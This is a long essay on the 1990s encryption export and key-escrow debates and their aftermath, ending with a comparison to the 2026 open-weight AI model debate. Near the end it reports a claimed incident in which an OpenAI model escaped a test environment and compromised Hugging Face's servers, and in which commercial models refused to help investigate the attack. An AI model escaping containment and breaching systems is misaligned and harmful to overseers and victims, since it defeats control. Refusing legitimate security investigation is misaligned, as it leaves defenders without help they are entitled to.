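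The government wanted access to calls and messages as well as stored files, without the user's knowledge. It wanted nearly all encryption to provide this access, and the rules of December 1996 required key holders to answer official requests within two hours, day or night. A business that loses the key to its files doesn't need to recover them secretly, and seldom needs to recover them that quickly. It can keep a spare key in a safe, and its staff will notice if someone uses it. "The Risks of Key Recovery" (1997) treats the owner's vigilance as the first defence against misuse, and secret access removes that defence because the owner doesn't know the key has been used.

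Abelson and colleagues identified several new weaknesses:

- **A second way in.** Ordinary encryption can give access only to people with the user's key. Key recovery adds another route that the user cannot see or control.
- **Insiders.** Staff at a recovery centre might sell or leak keys out of greed or ideology, or under blackmail. A government might use its access to help its own country's companies.
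- **Concentrated targets.** A thief who breaks into one user's computer gets one user's secrets, but a thief who breaks into a recovery centre might get those of all its customers. In one simple design, each user's software encrypts its session keys with the centre's single public key, so anyone who steals the matching private key can read everything. Several commercial products worked in almost this way.
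- **Old messages.** Two phones can create a key for a call and destroy it when the call ends, after which nobody can decrypt a recording. This property is called forward secrecy. Key recovery removes it, because someone must keep the means of decrypting the call.

Safeguards can reduce these risks, but they have drawbacks. Splitting each key between two agents, as Clipper did, means that a thief must steal from both, but it at least doubles the agents' costs, and someone must still assemble the whole key for the police. Releasing a key for one call exposes less than releasing a master key for all of a suspect's traffic, but it requires many more requests.

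The authors thought scale would make everything harder. They expected a full system to involve thousands of products and recovery agents, millions of users and hundreds of billions of session keys. The United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies. For each request, a recovery centre would have to confirm the officer's identity, check the court order, find the right user and time period, recover the key, send it securely and record what it had done. Anyone who stole an officer's digital signature could forge requests for more keys.

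A hypothetical calculation shows why the number of agencies matters. Suppose each of the 17,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being the source of a fraudulent request that succeeds. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one success somewhere in a year is:

1 − 0.9999^17,000 ≈ 82%

The group estimated that the total cost could reach many billions of dollars. In Nextgov's *Experts pan administration's key-recovery infrastructure* (1997), Blaze said that key recovery took something cryptographers could do "essentially for free" and made it expensive.

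Supporters of key recovery said that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks and that companies in the Key Recovery Alliance were already building such products. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues replied in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (1998) that many of these products served narrow business uses. The government's export tests checked that an authorised person could recover a key, but did not test the harder requirement that nobody else could.

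The group said that weighing the benefits of key recovery against its costs was outside its scope. Its work therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the slogan "no safe compromise". It gives strong reasons to expect key recovery to be less secure than encryption without it, but does not show that the loss of security would exceed the value to the police. Exceptional access always creates an extra way in, but the group's statement that nobody knew how to run such a system securely was about the engineering of 1997.

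### Lost markets and foreign suppliers

Industry objected mainly to export limits. American computer companies made about half their sales abroad, so a product they could not export had to earn back its costs from half the market. Writing a second version with shorter keys was fairly cheap, but marketing and supporting two versions was expensive. Netscape offered Americans a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption and a free download with weaker encryption, and far more of them used the download.

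The National Research Council heard of an American bank that wanted encryption for its branch in China. The State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract. The foreign policy sanction had hindered an American company trying to protect its own data.

Officials told the panel that they approved nearly all licence applications and that the controls did not hurt sales. Vendors answered that they did not apply when officials had warned them in preliminary talks to expect a refusal. If so, the approval rate left out many products that the controls blocked. Some companies would speak only in confidence because they feared that criticism would hurt their next application.

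Measuring the loss was difficult for both sides. A foreign customer who expects licensing trouble may never invite an American firm to bid, which leaves no record of a lost sale. It was also unclear how much of a product's price to count. Customers bought the office program Lotus Notes to work together, but it would not have sold without encryption. The panel could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It was confident only of a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year, which it expected to grow.

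Opponents argued that controls were futile because of foreign competition. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, including American ones. Zimmermann compared trying to stop encryption to trying to "legislate the tides and the weather". He said he had written PGP from published research and that programmers anywhere could do the same.

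The government answered that most people do not seek out specialist software. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in January 1996 found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. The National Research Council also examined brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products in the count and found serious flaws, including a British program that accepted a one-character key. The panel had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average, but the flaws showed that a count of products is a poor measure of how much protection they give.

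The panel accepted part of each side's case. Export controls had slowed the worldwide use of encryption, because American companies dominated the software market and foreign firms had not yet filled the gap. But the controls could not stop major foreign powers, which designed their own codes, or motivated users, who could download a program. The low use of encryption abroad also did not prove that controls worked, since few Americans used it either. The argument that controls were futile was therefore strong for determined users but weak for the mass market, where the government mainly wanted to delay the spread of encryption.

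### The National Research Council's advice

The panel behind the 1996 study included a former attorney general and a former deputy director of the NSA, according to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*. One member, Peter Neumann, later co-wrote the 1997 report on key recovery, so the two studies were not wholly independent. The 13 of the panel's 16 members who had security clearances judged that the public could debate encryption policy reasonably without classified facts.

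The National Research Council concluded that wider use of encryption would bring more benefit than harm and that its spread was inevitable in the long run. It also rejected the usual contrast between privacy and policing, since encryption prevents crimes such as the theft of trade secrets. It recommended that no law bar any form of encryption inside the United States.

It took a middle position on exports, advising the government to relax the controls progressively but not eliminate them. It said companies should be able to export 56-bit products easily, and stronger products should go quickly to approved foreign firms that agreed to provide decrypted data in response to a lawful request. The remaining controls would give intelligence agencies time to adapt. Zimmermann told the Senate that freeing 56-bit products would come too late. He cited a design by Michael Wiener, a Canadian researcher,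 for a $1 million machine that would find a 56-bit key in three and a half hours on average.

The panel also advised the government to try escrow for its own communications before promoting it to others. Nobody had run escrow on a large scale, and no evidence showed that it would solve the main problems facing the police. The panel thought the police would benefit more from further research into new investigative methods.

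Its proposal for criminal law came closest to the idea of punishing the crime. It said Congress should seriously consider penalties for using encrypted communications with intent to commit a federal crime. Such a law would burden the guilty and leave everyone else free to use encryption. The police objection, which Freeh had already raised about warrants, was that prosecutors must prove a crime before a court can punish it, and encryption may hide the proof.

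Some opponents also applied this principle selectively. Zimmermann opposed building surveillance technology that a police state could use, even if the law punished officials who misused it. He could defend the difference by pointing out that a government, unlike an ordinary criminal, controls the police and can change the law. But his position shows that he, too, thought some technologies were too dangerous to control only by punishing misuse.

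### The opponents' predictions

The National Research Council and opponents of the controls made these forecasts between 1993 and 1997. The forecasts about key recovery applied only if the government got the system it wanted.

1. October 1993, revenue at risk: The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion of US companies' revenue was at risk because they could not sell software with 56-bit or comparable encryption worldwide.

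2. December 1995, lost sales by 2000: The Computer Systems Policy Project, another industry group, estimated that US companies would have $3 billion to $6 billion a year in sales of encryption products at risk, and $30 billion to $60 billion in sales of associated computer systems. Reason later described up to $60 billion as possible lost sales for encryption manufacturers, although that figure was for computer systems.

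3. December 1995, electronic commerce: The same group valued the opportunities from doing business electronically at $280 billion to $560 billion by 2000. Opponents of export controls argued that companies might not pursue them if networks seemed insecure.

4. 1996, foreign substitution: The National Research Council warned that export controls might stimulate significant foreign competition. It thought American firms would struggle to win customers back once foreign products were in place.

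5. 1996, spread despite controls: The National Research Council expected widespread private use of encryption, in the United States and abroad, in the long run. Zimmermann predicted that all digital communication devices would use it.

6. 1996, police adaptation: The National Research Council expected encryption to impair some investigations significantly. It was almost certain, however, that new technical capabilities would help the authorities collect information more than pressing escrow on an unwilling market would.

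7. June 1996, political abuse: Zimmermann warned that a future government could use a network built for surveillance to watch all its opponents, and that it might be "the last government we ever elect".

8. May 1997, abuse and error: Abelson and colleagues considered it inevitable that a global key recovery system would sometimes release the wrong key or otherwise compromise security, and would be more open to fraudulent requests.

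9. May 1997, encryption in commerce: Abelson and colleagues predicted that companies and individuals would become increasingly reluctant to move private business online without secure networks. They expected about 100 million internet users by 2000, most of them regularly encrypting their communications.

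## How the predictions of the 1990s turned out

The federal government dismantled its encryption controls in steps between 1996 and 2000. It gave up key recovery first and limits on key length a year later. Forecasters on both sides had made poor predictions, especially about dates and sums of money. For more than a decade police could read almost everything they tapped, until encryption began to block hundreds of wiretaps a year. American software companies kept their lead, although the industry had warned of enormous losses.

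### The retreat, step by step

When the Commerce Department took over export controls on commercial encryption on 30 December 1996, companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build key recovery into later ones. On 16 September 1998, before the two years were up, the administration stopped requiring key recovery plans, according to the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998). It also put 56-bit products under a licence exception, which let companies export them without individual licences once officials had reviewed them. Companies could export encryption of any strength to some foreign buyers, including subsidiaries of American companies and, in 45 countries, insurers, online merchants and health organisations other than drug manufacturers.

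Exactly a year later, the administration also dropped its export limits on key length. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999) allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to non-government buyers after a technical review, except in seven countries the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. Exporters still had to report many sales afterwards, and most sales to foreign governments still needed a licence.

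Officials were inconsistent about whether this was a relaxation. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Attorney General Janet Reno said the announcement "substantially relaxes export controls", but later answered "No" when a reporter asked whether she considered it a relaxation of restrictions. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre also rejected the word. He argued that the old rules had varied so much by country, industry and key length that they caused mistakes and security risks, and that the new ones were simply a different approach. Reno acknowledged that more terrorists and criminals would use encryption as a result. She offered the police a technical support centre at the FBI and a bill that, by her own account, gave them no new power to obtain evidence. Competing bills in Congress to rewrite the export policy never became law,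 according to the Congressional Research Service's history of the debate, *Encryption Technology*.

The new policy took effect on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let a company ship to non-government buyers 30 days after submitting a complete request for review, unless officials told it otherwise. Programmers who published source code without charging royalties needed no review and only had to email the department a copy or the web address. Posting the code where anyone could download it no longer counted as knowingly exporting it to a banned country. The rules now allowed the kind of publication that had led to a three-year criminal investigation of Zimmermann.

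Later changes removed more of the paperwork. In October 2000, a rule in the Federal Register ended the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, and let companies sell to those governments on the same terms as to private buyers. In March 2021, the Commerce Department stopped requiring email notification for published source code that uses standard cryptography, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*.

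Some export controls remain. The current regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items*, requires a licence to export controlled encryption products anywhere except Canada, but exceptions cover most exports. People who publish source code must notify the government only if the code uses "non-standard" cryptography, which broadly means secret or proprietary methods that no recognised standards body has approved. Companies must still submit any non-standard cryptography in their products for review before export, as well as cryptographic libraries and modules, according to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021).

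### Wiretaps that police could not read

Freeh warned in 1995 that criminals' telephone conversations would become indecipherable unless the government acted soon. Congress later required the courts to count the wiretaps in which police encountered encryption and those in which it prevented them from obtaining the plain text. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2004* lists only two such encounters that year, and police read the messages in both. From 2000 to 2011, police encountered encryption in 109 wiretaps and overcame it every time, according to The Verge Today's *Government wiretaps foiled by encryption for the first time*. In 2015, police encountered encryption in only 7 state and 6 federal wiretaps out of more than 4,100 authorised, according to The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016).

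The numbers then rose quickly. Code and Dagger's *5 Things You (Probably) Didn't Know About Wiretaps* lists 57 state and 68 federal cases for 2016. The table adds state and federal figures from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2021*, its reports for 2023 and 2024, and its latest, *Wiretap Report 2025*.

| Year | Wiretaps that met encryption | Wiretaps police could not decrypt | Share not decrypted |
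|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 359 | 332 | 92% |
| 2023 | 472 | 425 | 90% |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 | 88% |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 | 93% |

The 486 failures in 2025 were 28 percent of the 1,735 wiretaps that judges authorised. Prosecutors had not filed reports on 329 of these wiretaps, so the failure rate among those with reports was about 35 percent. Freeh was wrong about the 15 years after his warning, but what he warned of now happens in a sizeable minority of wiretaps.

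These counts may understate the problem. An FBI spokesman told reporters in 2016 that agents recognised when they would probably meet encryption and did not waste time on such cases (The Washington Times, 2016). Authorised wiretaps fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2025, which fits that explanation. However, the Administrative Office attributes part of the latest fall to the Drug Enforcement Administration clearing a backlog and to staff losses at the Department of Homeland Security. The counts also do not include how many blocked wiretaps still produced useful evidence from unencrypted calls. The 2025 wiretaps had led to 5,633 arrests by the end of that year.

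For months, FBI leaders said that encryption had kept agents out of nearly 7,800 devices in 2017. In May 2018 the bureau admitted a counting error, and *The Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

### What police could read instead

While message contents became harder to read, people began to leave far more data elsewhere. Much of it is metadata, which is information about a communication, such as who called whom, when and from where. In *Carpenter v. United States*, a robbery case the Supreme Court decided in 2018, investigators had obtained 12,898 location points for one man's phone over 127 days. A 1990s wiretap could not have supplied such a record. The Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain one.

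Police also began to search location data without a suspect in mind. With a geofence warrant, they ask a company which phones were near a crime scene. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020. Police can also lose this kind of access. In December 2023 Google announced that it would store users' location history on their own phones, where it could not search the data for police.

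European police have sometimes broken into encrypted systems. French and Dutch investigators hacked EncroChat, a phone network popular with organised criminals, in 2020. By June 2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, counted 6,558 arrests from the operation. The National Research Council's forecast that new technical capabilities would help the authorities more than escrow has held up well, although location records and hacking cannot replace every conversation that encryption hides; metadata may show that two suspects met, for example, but not what they planned.

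Intelligence agencies also found ways around encryption. Jarvis and Martin describe BULLRUN, a secret programme of the NSA and its British counterpart to defeat commonly used encryption, which the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Its methods included inserting weaknesses into commercial products and influencing international standards. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had engineered a flaw in a standard random-number generator, which encryption software uses to make keys. The security company RSA, which had campaigned against Clipper, made that generator the default in one of its products. A leaked British document dates the wider effort to around 2000, when the public controls ended. The NSA apparently turned to secret access after losing the public argument for open access.

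### Strong encryption by default came late

Baker had feared in 1994 that every ordinary phone might have a compatible "encrypt" button by 2004. Encryption did spread to ordinary phones, but about a decade later than he feared. In 2011, Apple introduced iMessage, which encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. In September 2014, it began to encrypt iPhones so that it could not unlock them for police. WhatsApp finished extending end-to-end encryption to its more than one billion users in April 2016. Encryption also spread on the web. Firefox loaded fewer than a third of web pages over encrypted connections in early 2014 and about four-fifths by 2020.

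The export controls probably caused part of this delay. American companies often gave all their customers the weak export version, and the Commerce Department and NSA acknowledged in their 1996 study that strong controls might have discouraged companies from improving security in general-purpose software. The Commerce Department still argued in 2001 that controls could be "very effective", because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography. It was defending its own rules, but its point about concentration was sound, because most people go without strong encryption if a few dominant products leave it out.

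However, the controls cannot explain the whole delay. Companies could export strong retail encryption from January 2000, yet they took another 11 to 16 years to make it the default for popular messaging. Encryption slowed busy servers, website owners had to buy certificates, and programs such as PGP were too hard for most people to use. Snowden's disclosures then gave American companies a commercial reason to show foreign customers that they were independent of the US government. The policy plausibly gave the agencies several extra years in the 1990s, but it is much harder to attribute the delay after 2000 to it.

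The table scores the government side's forecasts.

| Forecast | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1994: losing electronic surveillance would lose the drug war, and unreadable encryption would bring a "horror show" | Untestable | Police never lost surveillance as a whole, and nobody defined a horror show |
| 1994: Clipper may become the usual standard for phone encryption | Wrong | Only AT&T shipped a full product |
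| 1994: ordinary phones may have compatible encryption by 2004 | Partly right | It came about a decade later, mostly through messaging apps |
| 1994: more countries will refuse to tolerate unreadable encryption | Partly right | Most allowed it in the 1990s, but Britain and Australia later passed laws that let officials demand help with access |
| 1995: criminals' calls will soon become indecipherable | Partly right | Encryption blocked no reported wiretap from 2000 to 2011, but 486 in 2025 |
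| 1996: export permission and fear of lost keys will make voluntary escrow attractive | Wrong | Companies wanted export permission without escrow |
| 1996: escrowed products, if widespread, will draw in criminals too | Untestable | They never became widespread |
| 1996: looser US exports may lead other countries to control imports | Mostly wrong | Europe opened its market further, though China and Russia restricted imports |
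| 1997: encryption without key recovery will "ultimately" devastate the fight against crime and terrorism | Wrong so far | Police lose evidence, but reported violent crime in the United States was lower in 2024 than in 2000 |

Crime rates depend on many things besides encryption, so the last row shows only that the predicted collapse has not happened. Baker told Jarvis and Martin in 2021 that the NSA had been right and that the worst consequences of unbreakable mass-market encryption were still to come.

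### Foreign products and lost sales

Opponents of export controls had said that foreign companies would fill any gap that American ones left. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, June 1999) identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard. The survey found foreign and American products comparable in quality on average. An industry group that opposed the controls paid for part of the survey.

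In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) tried to repeat a 1999 survey of foreign encryption products. They found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Very few products from the 1999 survey were still there. The two totals can't be compared to measure growth or decline, because the 1999 total covers only foreign products and the researchers collected their data differently. Both surveys show that a ban in one country would leave a determined buyer with hundreds of alternatives. Neither counted users, which is what mattered to officials worried about the mass market.

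The best example of a foreign company gaining from the controls was Brokat, a German supplier of internet banking software. It offered stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. A 1998 advisers' report, which Hoffman and colleagues reprint, put its share of the European internet banking market at half. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, but it had led customers to its other products. But Brokat became insolvent in 2001, after the dot-com crash.

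Industry's forecasts of total losses were far larger than any loss researchers could demonstrate. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted that the existing policy would cost the US economy $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002. Publicity about the forecasts also left out caveats. *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (DRG, 1996), a January 1996 newspaper brief posted to the cypherpunks list, gave the top of an industry estimate for 2000 as the cost of the ban.

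Elwell (2000), in *Export Controls*, explained why even an accurate figure for lost sales would exaggerate the national cost. If a company loses an export order, its workers and equipment can still make something else, although less profitably. Elwell put the one-time loss to the economy at between 5 and 35 percent of the lost sales. He applied this to a 1995 estimate that all US export controls together, on everything from machine tools to encryption, prevented between $10 billion and $40 billion in sales:

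low estimate: 0.05 × $10 billion = $0.5 billion

high estimate: 0.35 × $40 billion = $14 billion

He thought the most likely figure was $2 billion to $4 billion, and warned that slower innovation could add a further cost of uncertain size. The industry's high forecast of $60 billion for encryption and related computer systems was larger than the highest estimate of sales lost to all export controls combined. The forecast still looks implausible, even though it was for a later year and a bigger market.

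The government relaxed the rules before most of these forecasts could be tested, so nobody can tell whether the predicted losses would have occurred. The Department of Commerce concluded in 2005 that the remaining rules would let American industry keep its lead in encryption. The department was judging its own policy, but foreign suppliers had not displaced the main American software companies.

### Export-grade ciphers that outlived the rules

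The controls did cause one kind of harm that took 15 years to appear. When a browser connects to a secure website, the browser and server first agree on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s engineers added weak "export-grade" methods so that American servers could communicate with browsers sold abroad. Some used 512-bit RSA keys, which were too short to be safe. After 2000 almost nobody needed these methods, but many servers still accepted them.

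In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which tricked modern browsers into using the old keys. It required an attacker who could alter traffic between the user and the website, for example on a public wireless network:

1. The browser asked the server for ordinary, strong RSA encryption.
2. The attacker changed the request to ask for the export-grade version.
3. The server sent a 512-bit key, signed with its genuine long-term key.
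4. Because of a programming error, the browser accepted the short key although it had never asked for one.
5. The attacker factored the key, recovered the secrets that protected the session, and could then read or alter the traffic.

Factoring a 512-bit key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers reused the same short key for long periods, so an attacker could factor it in advance. Over a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates were initially open to the attack.

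Logjam, which another group announced that May, forced a similar downgrade in Diffie and Hellman's method of agreeing on keys. This time the fault was in the protocol itself. The server signed the numbers used to create the key but not the choice of method, so a browser could not tell that someone had switched the connection to the export version. The researchers spent a week on preparatory computation for one 512-bit number that 82 percent of the servers vulnerable to Logjam used. They could then break each connection that used it in about a minute.

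Bad programming and neglected servers partly caused both flaws. But engineers had included the weak encryption methods to satisfy export law, and those methods endangered Americans whom the law was never meant to restrict. Neither flaw involved key escrow, so they are evidence of the lasting harm from weakened encryption, not of the danger of stolen recovery keys.

### Salt Typhoon and mandated access

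The hacking campaign known as Salt Typhoon is the closest large American case for evidence about built-in access. In October 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had entered the networks of US telephone companies and might have reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed the main points in November. The hackers had stolen many customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about surveillance that police had requested under court orders.

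The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone companies to make their networks open to lawful interception. The Congressional Research Service explains that the law does not make companies decrypt what customers have encrypted themselves. The intercept systems therefore hold no master key to private messages, unlike the recovery centres the government wanted in the 1990s.

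Salt Typhoon shows that a foreign government could get into major American carriers and take sensitive records of lawful surveillance that might reveal which of its agents the FBI was watching. The public evidence does not show that the interception law gave the hackers their way in. According to government advisories, they exploited known flaws in routers and other network equipment. Officials have also not confirmed that the hackers used the wiretap systems to listen to calls. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which would protect the contents of messages from such an intrusion.

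An earlier case in Greece is stronger evidence for the cryptographers' warning, because unknown intruders used the access feature itself to eavesdrop. In 2004 and 2005 they activated interception software built into Vodafone Greece's switches and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. These calls were also unencrypted, so the case does not show how often a key recovery system would have failed, but it makes the cryptographers' fears about such systems more credible.

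The opponents' forecasts score as follows.

| Forecast | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1993: export limits put $6–9 billion of US revenue at risk | Untestable | "At risk" does not say how much companies would actually lose |
| 1995: up to $6 billion of encryption sales and $60 billion of computer system sales at risk by 2000 | Untestable | The government eased the rules first, though the higher figure looks implausible |
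| 1995: electronic commerce worth $280–560 billion by 2000, if networks are secure | Untestable | Online trade grew, but nobody knows how much the controls held back |
| 1996: controls may stimulate foreign competition that is hard to reverse | Partly right | Foreign suppliers multiplied, but American companies kept their lead |
| 1996: private encryption will become widespread | Right | Most web traffic and the largest messaging services now use it |
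| 1996: encryption will impair some investigations, but new capabilities will help police more than escrow would | Largely right | Police lost some wiretaps and gained location data and hacking tools, though nobody tried escrow on a large scale |
| 1996: a future government could use a surveillance network against all its opponents | Untestable | The government never built the escrow network |
| 1997: global key recovery will release wrong keys and attract fraud | Untestable | No such system existed, though the Greek case supports the concern |
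| 1997: business will hesitate without secure networks, and most of about 100 million users will regularly encrypt by 2000 | Partly right | Secure web connections did help online shopping, but about 400 million people were online by 2000 and few encrypted their email |

### Why the government gave in

The prediction that encryption would spread was correct, but that does not mean it persuaded the government to abandon key escrow. Jarvis and Martin, of Royal Holloway, University of London, interviewed 11 people from government, industry and advocacy groups about the end of key escrow. They concluded that it ended mainly because industry feared losing foreign markets.

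The interviewees gave little credit to Zimmermann's program. Denning said PGP had "no impact at all" because ordinary people found it too hard to use. McConnell, the co-chair of the administration's encryption committee, called it "background noise" and said the court cases over source code never came up as a material factor in its discussions of escrow. He recalled that the committee was more receptive to industry's arguments than to those about privacy. By late 1997, officials generally felt that encryption was spreading anyway and that they were only holding back American companies.

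Foreign governments strengthened industry's case against escrow. A 1997 policy paper from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, did not endorse escrow, and the European Commission rejected it that October. American companies could then argue that even allies would refuse products if Washington held the keys. Baker recalled that nobody examined this claim closely. He thought companies might have made escrow acceptable by keeping each country's keys in that country, under its own courts.

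Some officials also saw an intelligence benefit in helping American exporters. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said it was better for foreigners to buy an American product than an Israeli, Russian or French one that the US government knew nothing about.

Only a fifth of the people the researchers approached for the study agreed to an interview, and some of those who credited industry had lobbied on its behalf. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed, saying that the court rulings were the "main driver" and that public anger over privacy had made the policy unworkable. Industry and privacy groups also helped each other. Baker said that Microsoft supported civil liberties groups and that together they were far more formidable than those groups alone.

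*Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) gives a different account of the Clipper chip, in which industry leaders supported it and Blaze's discovery of the access-field flaw ended it. The accounts are partly compatible, since AT&T agreed to sell Clipper phones and software companies led the later fight against escrow. But the administration kept promoting escrow for about three years after Blaze published his results, so his attack alone cannot explain why the whole policy ended.

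Jarvis and Martin also date the end of escrow to late 1997, more than two years before most export limits ended. In May 1999, a federal appeals court panel sided with Bernstein, holding that the licensing rules violated free speech. We cannot tell from the interviews about escrow how much that ruling influenced the export decision four months later. At the briefing, Hamre denied that corporate pressure caused the change, but he had an obvious reason to deny it.

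Commercial pressure probably did the most to end escrow, with help from foreign governments, cryptographers and privacy campaigners. The civil-liberties arguments may have been correct, but the outcome does not prove that they were, or that they would have won without wealthy allies. People who cite the 1990s as a victory for open technology should therefore ask whether companies would have fought as hard if strong encryption had hurt sales.

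### Renewed demands for access

James Dempsey, who opposed escrow while at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Jarvis and Martin that the legal default had changed since the 1990s. At that time, the limits on encryption stayed in place if nothing was done. Strong encryption is now the default, so governments that want access must make companies change products that people already use.

In January 2025 Britain's Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most iCloud data, including backups, so that Apple holds no key. *The Washington Post* revealed the order in February and reported that it covered users worldwide. Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain rather than build the access, and challenged the order before a tribunal. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence,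 announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The US government, which had asked its allies to accept key escrow in the 1990s, was now objecting to an ally's access to Americans' data. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September that covered only British users.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material. A service cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages on its servers, so in practice it would have to scan them on users' phones before encryption. Germany's opposition in October 2025 stopped a version with compulsory scanning. In November the member states agreed on a text that left scanning voluntary, and then had to negotiate it with the European Parliament.

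In June 2025 the Commission also published a broader plan for lawful police access to data, which promised a technology roadmap on encryption in 2026 and new decryption tools for Europol from 2030. The roadmap was meant to find ways for police to reach encrypted data without weakening cybersecurity, as the Clinton administration had tried to do with Clipper.

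## The encryption precedent in the debate over open-weight models

In July 2026 the American and Chinese governments both signalled that they might restrict open-weight AI models. According to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), the United States seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist, and China was apparently considering restricting exports of its own companies' models. American officials suspected Chinese developers of distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a rival's model.

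The dispute that followed resembles the crypto wars, but two of its main statements, an industry letter and a reply from the head of Anthropic, do not mention encryption. Other writers cite the 1990s debates but disagree about what lessons to draw from them.

### An industry letter and a dissident's laptop

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and Mozilla, signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own and let customers keep control of their data. They conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought that defenders against cyberattacks needed models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models could fail in ways outsiders could not detect. They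 wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

The signatories took their precedent from the open-source software movement of the 1980s, and Microsoft (2026) published an August version that kept that precedent. Programmers in the movement shared code for others to inspect and improve, and their successors' software now supports most of the internet. The comparison works best for flaws, which are more likely to be fixed when more people look for them. Outside researchers could measure how often a face-recognition model names the wrong person. But when the model correctly names a stranger, there is no flaw to fix, and the researchers could not undo that person's exposure.

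Alex Gladstein, who helps activists use AI tools through the Human Rights Foundation, draws on that work to make a case closer to the one Zimmermann made to the Senate about PGP. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026), he imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight with an AI model. If she uses a hosted model, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them and a spy can steal them. Hosted services also usually require a credit card, which excludes many people under authoritarian rule. A model on her own laptop avoids both problems.

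This argument supports using a model in private, which is different from a right to identify other people. Nobody else loses privacy when the dissident drafts a leaflet in secret, but if she runs a face search, secrecy keeps the person in the photograph from finding out. A police informer could search for her in the same way. Gladstein's examples include online museums for political prisoners and apps for the families of jailed dissidents, neither of which requires identifying an unknown person. His argument would justify releasing a specialised identification model only if dissidents gained more from it than the people hunting them did.

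The argument applies more directly to general-purpose models, which may be able to do both kinds of work. Gladstein says models small enough for a phone are too weak for the AI assistants that activists need. A rule that restricted only the most capable open models could therefore take away the ones he wants activists to have.

### Writers who cite the crypto wars

Coin Center, a group that campaigns on cryptocurrency policy, explicitly compares the debate over open-weight models to the 1990s encryption debates. The main example in its *America Should Out-Open China*, from the summer of 2026, is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. An OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial models, but they refused to process the attack commands. It finished the investigation with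 GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, so the stolen credentials never left its control.

Coin Center compares the models' refusals to the Clipper chip. Criminals would not have volunteered to use Clipper, and Coin Center calls safety rules that bind only defenders "friendly fire". The incident does show that safeguards can obstruct legitimate work. However, Clipper gave the authorities a way into a tool that worked, whereas these models would not do the work at all. An AI company could lift the restrictions for vetted investigators without publishing any weights, but the investigators would have to trust the company with the stolen credentials.

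In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, the computer security specialist Alec Muffett argues that attempts to control software fail. He gives three examples: Unix source code, cryptography, and copied music and films. AT&T supplied Unix code to universities under strict licences, which people largely ignored. Muffett dates this arrangement from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux became a credible free replacement. By his dates, AT&T's restrictions lasted about 20 years despite the copying, which would be a success for a policy that aimed only at delay. They lost their importance when programmers wrote a substitute.

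Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites the crypto wars in support of regulating chips instead of model weights. He argues that export rules work reasonably well for physical goods but poorly for software, and that model weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". Under his proposal, chips would keep signed records of large training runs, and an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would check those records.

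Chips can be smuggled too, and Gomes himself reports that one network moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also notes that people can now run smaller models on consumer hardware, where rules for large training runs would have little effect.

### The case for caution

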